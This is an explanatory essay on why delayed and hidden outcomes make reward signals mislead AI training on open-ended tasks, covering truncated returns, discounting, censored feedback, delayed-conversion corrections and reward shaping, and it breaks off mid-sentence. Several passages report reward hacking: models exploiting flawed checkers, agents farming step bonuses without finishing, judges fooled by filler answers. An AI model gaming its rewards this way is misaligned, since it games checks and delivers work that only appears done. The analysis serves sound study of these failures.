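# Why delayed and partially observable outcomes make reward signals mislead AI systems on open-ended tasks

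## What a reward signal records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use it in the later stages of training language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents. The score usually comes soon after the act, when a person compares two answers they have just read or a program runs some tests. But people now give these systems tasks with effects that continue for weeks or that the scorer never sees. Training then favours whatever looks good at the time of scoring, which may not serve the task's purpose.

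### Reward, policy and return

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, describe an agent that at each time step observes a state, picks an action, and one step later receives a reward, which is always a single number. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to each possible answer. The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of action:

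G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Here n is the last step of an episode, which might be one game or one trip through a maze. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Rewards in this setup can come late. In chess, the natural scheme gives no reward until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A learner can still discover that a sacrifice on move twelve was a good idea, because the win falls inside the same episode and counts toward the same sum. But when an outcome falls after step n, no term of the sum includes it, so no algorithm can learn about it from the rewards. Sutton and Barto leave this problem to the designer, who has to choose rewards that "truly indicate what we want accomplished".

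### Two ways of scoring a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers train a model on example questions and answers until it follows instructions.
2. They show people several answers to the same prompt, record which ones people prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to turn those preferences into a score.
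3. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model usually restrains this step, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

In the standard version, Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer gets a single score. The episode doesn't include anything the reader does with the answer afterwards. Developers can model a longer conversation as a longer episode, but that episode also leaves out whatever happens after it ends.

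The other common method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a programming problem, the model might write eight solutions, and a checker runs each against unit tests, which feed the code a chosen input and compare the output with the right one. A solution earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A popular algorithm then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the two passing programs score about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. Training makes the passing programs more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in such checks, point out that this procedure amplifies whatever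 the checker accepts, including solutions it accepts by mistake.

Both methods produce a feedback signal, the measurement developers use to train or select a system. The evaluator is the person or model whose judgement produces the signal. The feedback window is the time between an action and its signal becoming final. It is perhaps a few minutes for a human comparison and often seconds for a small test suite.

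### Proofs and open-ended tasks

How much a short window leaves out depends on the task. It leaves out the least for a machine-checked proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The result is immediate and covers nearly everything that matters, because a valid proof stays valid.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that a proof assistant's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Mismatches do occur. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that cannot be proved.

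Ordinary software can get fairly close to this. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and AWS AI Labs trained models using rewards from a program verifier, which checks whether code meets a formal specification on all inputs, not just the tested ones. On new code-generation problems from one benchmark, the share of programs that passed the verifier rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The researchers still needed a separate audit to reject solutions that altered the specification or assumed what they were supposed to prove.

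An open-ended task, such as giving advice, maintaining software or doing research, has no complete, immediate check of success. One can usually check something straight away, such as whether the code runs or the advice answers the question, but the check covers only part of the job. Tasks are open-ended to different degrees. "Keep this codebase in good shape" is much more open-ended than "make this test pass", which can be checked almost completely by running the test.

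### Three parts of the true objective

The true objective is what the task is for, counting all its consequences. For any action, those consequences fall into three parts:

- what the evaluator sees within the feedback window;
- late consequences, which occur after the window closes;
- hidden consequences, which the evaluator never observes, whenever they occur.

The last two overlap, since an effect can arrive in a year and still go unobserved. To add things up, count such an effect once. Let S be the value of what the evaluator sees in time and U the value of everything else. If the signal measures S correctly, training prefers action A to action B whenever S(A) is larger than S(B). Action B is nevertheless the better one if

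U(B) − U(A) > S(A) − S(B).

Leaving U out does no harm when U is the same for both actions or favors the same action as S. The second case is probably common, since a clear explanation pleases the reader now and prevents mistakes later. The omission does harm when U and S favor different actions and the difference in U is larger. When two answers are equally fluent, the difference in S is tiny, so even a small opposing difference in U is enough to make training choose the worse answer.

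Four familiar signals divide up as follows.

| Signal | Recorded in the window | Comes later | Possibly never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the answer | Whether the advice worked | Effects on other people |
| Passed test suite | Right output on the tested inputs | How hard the code is to change | Wrong output on other inputs |
| Accepted edit | The user kept the change | Whether somebody reverts it | Faults in lines the user skimmed |
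| Judge model's score | How the text looks to another model | What happens when someone acts on it | Work that the text misreports |

A thumbs-up is a decent signal when the user can judge success immediately, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. Their criticism concerns relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the outcomes that matter, such as regret or steady progress, appear days or weeks later, and platforms rarely observe whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it. An accepted edit is a somewhat better signal because it records something the user did and not just an opinion, but it leaves out everything that happens after the user accepts the edit.

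A test suite can contain very few tests. MBPP, a widely used set of small Python tasks, has about three tests per task, while an extended version has about a hundred. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training coding models, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Tests don't reveal a bug that occurs only on an untested input. A customer may enter that input months later, but the training run will have ended by then, so the failure can't affect its reward.

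Judge models, which are language models that grade other models' work, can misjudge even work they can see in full. Gupta and Joshi collect results in which judges approved responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase and no answer. Such responses raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both now old models.

### Random noise and systematic error

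A signal can therefore record even the visible part wrongly, and the kind of error matters more than its frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that depends on neither the question nor the answer, once we account for whether the answer is correct. A tired rater who ticks the wrong box one time in ten, whatever the question or answer, adds random noise. Systematic error depends on what is in the question or the answer, as when a rater always favours the longer answer.

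Random noise averages out over many examples. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. A good answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a bad one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good answers still earn more. Rad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by adding such noise to the rewards of a small coding model. As long as the gap stayed above zero, the noise mainly slowed learning. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found much the same across several model families in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 points when the amount of training was fixed.

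*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) objects that random noise is a poor model of the errors real checkers make, because real checkers mostly follow fixed rules and so repeat their mistakes. The objection seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the results on random noise, since the two sets of studies examined different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi reconcile them in the same way.

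Egashira and colleagues show how much damage repeated errors can do. They trained models to add decimal numbers, a task with a perfect checker, and planted faults in that checker. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation Python code with an arbitrary number as its output, and ended with 0.6% of sums right, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3% rather than collapsing, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near-misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

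Models do not learn to exploit every systematic error in their reward, however. Zhang trained the same small models on the same tasks twice, once with MBPP's original tests and once with the larger suite. The weaker original tests kept rewarding the same wrong programs, and in one model nearly half of those mistaken rewards went to code with real bugs. This inflated measured reward by 8.37 points. Yet after 400 training steps, performance on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points between the two versions. The models already wrote these kinds of wrong programs before training, and the share of such programs did not grow. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were short, so the result is weak evidence about large agents. It does suggest that a systematic error does the most harm when the policy can find it and gain reward by repeating it.

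Leaving a consequence out of the reward usually causes a systematic error. If reassuring answers carry a risk that shows up later, their scores all omit that risk and are therefore too high. Collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of how people felt at the end of the conversation, but it doesn't measure what happened to them months later. Training heavily to maximize that estimate then runs into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

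### Waiting and looking

Late and hidden consequences need different fixes. An evaluator can capture late consequences by waiting, since a rating held back for a month can reflect that month's events. Waiting doesn't help when the evaluator can't observe the consequence, a problem researchers call partial observability. If a coding agent deletes a log file that no test reads, the deletion happens before the evaluation window closes, but the evaluator still won't know about it a year later. Detecting it would require a test that checks the logs.

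An outcome can be both delayed and hidden from the people who train the system. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a stomach pain that has lasted three weeks, and the assistant replies that it is probably diet and they can ignore it. The person is relieved and gives a thumbs-up within the minute. Most of the time the advice turns out fine, but in a few cases the pain is the first sign of something serious, and a doctor finds it eight months later than they might have. By then the rating has long been final. The company that trains the assistant does not learn of the harm, because the diagnosis goes into a hospital's records and the person does not reopen an old chat to change the rating.

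Extending the feedback window to a year would not help by itself, because no information would arrive during that year. The company would also need a way to learn the outcome, such as a follow-up message asking how things went. It would then learn the diagnosis, though late, from the people who replied, but those who became most ill may be the least likely to reply. The company would still have to work out which earlier actions caused the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. The person may also have asked two friends, and nobody observes what would have happened if the person had seen a doctor in week three.

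## Consequences that arrive after the signal is collected

A late consequence differs from an immediate one only in its date, so one can calculate what happens when the signal leaves it out. Let Rₖ be the value of an action's effects k months after the action, and let n be the last month in which it has any. The full return counts every month. If the signal becomes final at month h, it counts only the months up to h:

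- full return: G = R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₕ + Rₕ₊₁ + … + Rₙ
- truncated return: Gₕ = R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₕ

Truncation gives effects up to month h a weight of one and all later effects a weight of zero, whatever their size. A good evaluator may still anticipate some of the later effects. For example, a code reviewer might give a fix a lower score because it looks hard to maintain, but that score reflects the reviewer's guess about maintenance rather than the work it actually requires.

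Truncating the signal at month h reverses the ranking of two actions when the one ahead at that point ends up behind. Suppose a developer can repair a fault in two ways. Fix X gains 10 units of value now but loses 2 a month to extra maintenance for the next twelve months. Fix Y gains 7 now and loses nothing later. Over the whole year, X totals 10 − 24 = −14 and Y totals 7.

| Window (months) | Fix X | Fix Y | Training prefers |
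|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | X |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | X |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Y |
| 6 | −2 | 7 | Y |
| 12 | −14 | 7 | Y |

X scores higher with a window of zero or one month and lower from two months on. A two-month window is therefore enough to get the order right, although it shows X as worse by only 1 when the full-year difference is 21. This depends on X's losses being spread evenly over the year. If X instead caused a single outage in month twelve that subtracted 24, its total would still be −14, but it would score higher in every window shorter than twelve months.

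Experiments on finished products also have a cut-off. Companies often compare two versions of a product in a short randomised trial, even when they care about long-term effects. Some methods predict long-term outcomes from early measurements, but Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) point out in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that these methods estimate the effect of a change that ends when the measurements are taken. This is a problem for permanent changes, such as a new interface that people use every day.

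### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning algorithms shrink later effects gradually instead of dropping them at a fixed date. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and an effect k steps away gets the weight γᵏ:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is 1, all rewards count equally. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. This number is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight. Rewards after the tenth step still count, and together they make up about 35% of the total weight.

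With monthly discounting, fix X is worth 10 − 2(γ + γ² + … + γ¹²). This is more than Y's 7 for any γ below about 0.6, an effective horizon of 2.5 months. X scores 8.0 at γ = 0.5 and −2.9 at γ = 0.9. If the harm is instead a single outage in month twelve, it is easier to miss, because X wins at any γ below about 0.84, an effective horizon of roughly six months.

The discount applies per step, so the effect of a given γ depends on how long a step lasts. A factor of 0.983 discounts little at each step, but if the algorithm applies it daily, it compounds to just under 0.6 over a month, and X again scores higher.

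A discount can be right. Tran and colleagues build one into their definition of the long-term outcome, and someone who really cares half as much about each successive month should choose X. But designers also have a mathematical reason to discount, because an endless sum of rewards may otherwise be infinite. A γ chosen for that reason may not match anyone's view of how much next year matters.

### The end of the episode as the cut-off

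Developers of language models have mostly stopped discounting future rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that "nearly all LLM training frameworks set γ = 1". Lambert explains that discounting is of little use in RLHF because each answer gets a single score.

Agents that use tools take many steps but often receive a single reward for the outcome. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent gets one reward when the interaction ends and zero before that. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a single outcome reward the standard recipe. In their setup, an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or reaches a turn limit.

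With a discount factor of γ = 1, delay does not reduce the weight of outcomes within an episode, but outcomes after it have zero weight. The length of the episode therefore determines which consequences can affect the reward. If a coding agent writes fix X, passes the tests and ends the task, the maintenance problems begin after the last reward, so training reinforces X anyway. A longer episode captures some of the damage. The final check may detect something broken by an edit in the first ten minutes of a five-hour run, but an edit in the last minute has almost no time to cause visible problems.

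Changing γ doesn't move this cut-off. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that when all episodes have the same length and the only reward comes at the end, discounting leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When episodes can end early, discounting adds a preference for finishing sooner. *GEM* (2025) shows this preference in a game where a model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. Lower values of γ moved the model towards the fewest guesses possible, which the paper gives as about 5.6 on average. On longer tasks this preference can do harm. Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened their agents' attempts and made them fail hard tasks, and that undiscounted returns worked better at all three model sizes they trained. There are good reasons to keep γ at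 1, but they concern what happens before the episode ends.

Developers could lengthen the episode instead. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, note that an episode can span several working sessions. A developer could define the task as "fix this fault and keep the program working through a year of simulated changes", so that the episode would include the maintenance work X creates. This takes more computing time and makes credit assignment harder. In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues repeatedly found that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

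### When "no complaint yet" counts as success

The truncated return accurately sums what has happened so far, but developers often have a cruder record that counts every case without a reported failure as a success. This includes failures that nobody has noticed yet. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event could show up.

Suppose that X fails in 10% of installations and Y in 5%, and that the failures of X take longer to appear. Only 20% of them surface within the window, against 80% of the failures of Y. For 1,000 installations of each fix, the counts are:

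| | Fix X | Fix Y |
|---|---|---|
| Installations that fail | 100 | 50 |
| Failures reported within the window | 20 | 40 |
| Failures recorded as successes | 80 | 10 |
| Measured failure rate | 2% | 4% |

The worse fix looks twice as good as the better one. More installations wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

The measured failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that surface in time. The order of two options flips when the ratio between their surfacing shares is larger than the ratio between their true failure rates. Here those ratios are 4 and 2. If the same share surfaced for both fixes, say 20%, the measured rates would be 2% and 1%, which are too low but in the right order. In *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018) rely on this property by assuming that every option has the same distribution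 of delays, so a fixed window shrinks all the estimates by the same factor.

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and observes only the payoff of the option it picked. The paper lets the delay before a payoff is observed depend on the payoff itself. Its example is clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to surface. The results observed so far may then overstate one option's payoff and understate another's, so the best option can look worse than its rivals.

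On Taobao, a large Chinese shopping app, a recommendation counts as successful when the user buys the item, but the buyer may ask for a refund weeks later. Luo, Xv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* that the two delays have opposite effects. Purchases that haven't happened yet make an item look worse than it is, while refunds that haven't happened yet make it look better. In their data, items with higher purchase rates generally had lower refund rates, so the early signal was mostly a good guide. But refund rates rose again among the items with the highest purchase rates, which a system that maximises purchases would favour.

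### Corrections from advertising

Advertising companies have worked on this problem for more than a decade, because they need to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase (a "conversion"), and the purchase can come long after the click. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle proposed an influential correction for conversions up to a month late. It adds a second model that predicts the delay. If the predicted delay has passed without a purchase, there probably won't be one. Before then, it is too early to tell.

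Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, set out the calculation. Each case has a hidden label, which records whether the event will happen eventually. Let p be the probability that it will, and let s be the share of such events that happen only after the time already elapsed. For a case with no event so far, the probability that one is still coming is

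p × s / (p × s + 1 − p).

For fix X, p is 0.10 and s is 0.8, so the probability is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. About 80 of the 980 installations with no complaint will still fail, and adding the 20 reported failures gives a total of 100. For fix Y, the probability is about 1%, so 10 of the 960 installations with no complaint will fail, and the total is 50. The correction correctly ranks Y above X. In practice, nobody knows p or s at the start, so the algorithm estimates the hidden labels, refits both models to them, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

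Later methods reach a similar result in other ways. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) weights each training example to correct for purchases that the log wrongly lists as non-purchases. Luo and colleagues apply such weights twice, once for late purchases and once for late refunds.

*Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) deals with conversion windows that range from 2 hours to 90 days, depending on the advertiser. The researchers divide the window into stretches, usually 3 to 10, and train a separate model for each to predict the conversions still to come when that stretch begins. The models learn from clicks old enough to show what happened in the relevant stretch. For a recent click, the system adds a prediction of the remaining conversions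 to those it has already seen.

Training only on cases whose window has closed avoids these problems but discards the newest data, which matters when users and advertisers keep changing their behaviour. Even so, Gaikwad (2026) proves in *Delay Complexity Dimension* that a moderate window can beat taking labels immediately when the total time for collecting data is fixed.

### What the corrections assume about delays

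All these corrections require accurate information about the delays for each option separately. If an analyst knows that 20% of X's failures and 80% of Y's surface in time, dividing the measured rates by those shares gives the true failure rates of 10% and 5%. If the analyst assumes 50% for both, the estimates are 4% and 8%, and X still looks better even though it is the worse fix.

Early data alone can't supply the missing shares. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which an option that always succeeds but whose successes are never reported produces the same data as one that always fails. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe a milder form, in which recent clicks could reflect either a high purchase rate with long delays or a low purchase rate with short ones. Older, complete records can distinguish between these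 two explanations if the delays haven't changed since.

Researchers therefore add assumptions of varying strength. Chapelle's model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. Yoshikawa and Imai object that real delays often don't and can rise and fall periodically, so they estimate the distribution's shape from the data. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also avoid a fixed shape but assume that the pattern of delays is relatively stable over time. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) observes that such corrections often assume that delays are the same in training and in later use. Gaikwad notes that the label is missing in exactly the censored cases, so estimating it always requires some model of the delay. Researchers still don't know under what conditions the data can determine that model.

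Bandit algorithms can work with weaker assumptions about delay if the learner can wait. Manegueu and colleagues let delays differ between options and assume only a known limit on how slowly late reports arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the delays, but the loss from delay in their guarantee then depends on the slowest reports. For two options whose success rates differ by 5 percentage points, that loss grows with the time it takes for 98.75% of all results, good and bad, to arrive. If more than 1.25% of results never arrive, the guarantee is useless.

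Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, relaxes this requirement. For the same two options, slightly more than 95% of the results from the worse one are enough, and none are needed from the better one. Han proves that at exactly 95%, worst-case losses keep growing in proportion to time. This makes sense because the missing 5% could all be failures, which would hide the whole difference between the options.

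These conditions are much easier to meet in advertising than in training an assistant. An advertising company has complete records for many old clicks, and it can usually trace a purchase back to the click that led to it. The company behind the assistant that dismissed a stomach pain has no such records to estimate the delays from. Even a company with good records of an older model's failures can't be sure that a new model's failures will take as long to appear. Training may also lengthen the delays, because if a month without complaints counts as success, postponing a failure past the month earns the same reward as preventing it.

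Investigating a random sample of the cases would help, since its failure rate doesn't depend on when people complain. By Gaikwad's analysis, if 20% of outcomes arrive within the window, 500 investigated cases add as much to the effective sample size as 2,500 ordinary ones. For the two fixes, an engineer could look for the fault in installations with no complaints. That would find unnoticed failures that have already happened, but not an outage that is still months away.

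## Rewarding intermediate steps in place of a late outcome

Some outcomes arrive before the feedback window closes but still provide little information for training, because they give only one number for the whole attempt. A coding agent may run several hundred commands before the final tests. Training then makes all of those commands more likely if the tests pass, including the pointless ones, and less likely if the tests fail, including the good ones. These errors cancel over enough attempts, since pointless commands appear about as often in failures as in successes. On a long task, canceling them out can take a very large number of attempts, so developers often reward intermediate steps, such as a test that starts passing or a move toward the goal.

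### How the noise grows with length

Suppose an attempt has n steps, and each one independently adds 1 to the final score or subtracts 1. A developer wants to know which of two ways of doing one particular step is better, and the true difference between them is 2 points. The other n − 1 steps also move the score, and together they give it a standard deviation of √(n − 1). With m attempts of each kind, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of

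√(2(n − 1)/m).

Getting this down to 1 point, half the true difference, takes m = 2(n − 1) attempts of each kind.

| Steps in the attempt | Standard deviation from the other steps | Attempts needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1,998 |

The noise grows with the square root of the task's length, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the length. The noise in a pass-or-fail reward can't keep growing this way, because the reward is always 0 or 1, but each step's effect on the reward usually shrinks as the task gets longer. If a bad step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%, estimating that difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 attempts with the step and 20,000 without it.

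Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, gives an example in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its announcement of a new model. An attempt in training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model might call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message, and then make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely changes the final reward, so that reward does little to discourage it.

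Rewarding the step itself removes the noise from all the other steps. In the example with n steps, one attempt of each kind would be enough to compare them. But somebody has to decide what a good step looks like, and a mistake in that decision introduces a systematic error into the reward.

### Bonuses that an agent can farm

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. They report, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

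Suppose a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it circles far from the goal with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings it about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away again, so it earns about 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, once. The circling bicycle has earned more after 17 laps and can keep going. A large reward for arriving only raises the number of laps it needs to get ahead, unless the designer also limits the time or discounts later rewards.

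A 2026 student course project at Stanford gives a small example of this in code repair. A controller chose among eight actions, such as editing a buggy program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping, while a fixed language model did the coding. In one version, the controller earned 1 point if it stopped with all the visible tests passing, and nothing otherwise. Another version added small rewards and penalties for individual steps, including rewards of 0.02 points for running the tests after an edit and 0.05 for writing a valid new test.

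With only the final reward, the controller repaired about 74% of the held-out programs. With the step rewards, it ended up repairing none in any of five training runs, although four of them had reached 80–90% early on. The controller had learned to keep running tests and avoid stopping, because stopping would have ended the bonuses. Its average attempt lasted 14.5 of a possible 20 steps, compared with 6.4 under the final reward alone. The students had already closed one loophole by giving a bonus only for the first test run after each edit, but performance still collapsed. They tried only one set of bonuses on a controller with fewer than 7,000 parameters, so the project is weak evidence about how often this happens in large systems.

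### Potential-based shaping

Adding step bonuses to a reward is called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the bonuses cancel when added up. With γ = 1, a course through four states collects

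[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted bonuses over n steps sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded and the task goes on forever, the first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

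For the bicycle, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, each metre of approach earns 1 point and each metre of retreat loses 1, so a full lap earns nothing. Klassen gives a simpler version in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that shuttles back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the move back also forfeits the 3 points, the pair loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

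The same check works for a coding agent. If the agent earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass, it can break a test and repair it again for another point. If the number of passing tests is used as the potential, the agent loses a point when it breaks the test and regains it when it repairs the test.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which people often overstate. No other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe in every environment, but a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular one, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Rewarding a milestone only once, for example, prevents farming, but it can still change which course of action scores highest, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes. If one route is 3 points worse than another but passes a milestone worth 5, the bonus makes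 the worse route score higher. Repeated bonuses are riskier because they can favour longer attempts and a delayed finish, as happened in the Stanford project.

The cancellation can also fail when an episode has a time limit. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the total bonus then still includes γⁿΦ(sₙ), and the last state sₙ depends on the policy. An agent could therefore gain by being in a state with high potential when time runs out. Bahrpeyma reports that the standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) again, whatever the agent did.

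Potential-based bonuses do not correct the original reward. By the theorem, they preserve the ranking that the designer's reward implies, including its mistakes. In the earlier software repair example, fix X scores 10 when the episode ends and fix Y scores 7, although X then causes 24 points of extra maintenance. With γ = 1 and the same starting point, X still leads by exactly 3 after the bonuses are added.

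It doesn't guarantee faster learning either. For simple learners that keep a table of estimates, Bahrpeyma explains, a potential works like a first guess at how good each state is, which the real rewards then correct. A good guess speeds up learning, but a potential doesn't necessarily work this way in large neural networks.

### Treating a promising state as a good one

A state's reward is what it delivers now, while its value also includes what is likely to follow. A half-finished repair, for example, has little reward but may have a high value. A designer can safely use an estimate of value as a potential, which rewards the agent only when the estimate rises and penalizes it when the estimate falls. If the designer instead gives the estimate itself as reward every time the agent is in the state, the agent can gain by staying there without finishing the repair.

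Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a little of this can be very harmful. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with reward 0;
- an intermediate state, with reward −1;
- a goal, with a large reward M.

The agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, while a move from the intermediate state always reaches the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state. A policy's score is its long-run average reward per step.

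With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Training therefore produces an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever, with a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible.

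Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from changes of scale and a constant, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to make staying in the intermediate state look best. Their main theorem shows that, for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the policy that maximises the mistaken reward gets the worst possible true score once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

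They identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive. First, the agent can't visit high-reward states often. Second, it can often visit some states that have high value but rewards well below average. Late outcomes tend to meet the first condition, since a patient recovers once and a project ends when it is finished. The second condition seems common too, because many preparatory steps are easy to repeat.

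The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where researchers in 2018 trained agents on a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there.

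Their other example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI earns reward for each short success, it could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward.

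This error can also arise unintentionally when developers learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Developers commonly assume that people compare only the rewards inside each clip, but people also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this perfectly when comparing single steps from the same state, the learned reward becomes the value plus a constant, given unlimited data, which is a complete conflation of reward and value. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

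Good evaluators who see only a short window can anticipate later effects, and their forecast belongs in the score if an attempt gets a single score at the end. But if a learned reward adds the same forecast at every step, the agent can be rewarded for it repeatedly.

One alternative is to score each action by its advantage, which is its expected return minus that of the best available action. The best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0, so an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues confirming that this preserves the best policies. But agents trained on a learned reward that only approximated the advantage did poorly.

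### Dividing the final reward in hindsight

Another approach leaves the final outcome as the main source of reward and works out afterwards which actions deserve the credit. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do this with a method called Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization, or HCAPO. The idea is that an action probably helped if it looks more likely once one knows that the attempt succeeded. On their household and shopping tasks, the method works as follows:

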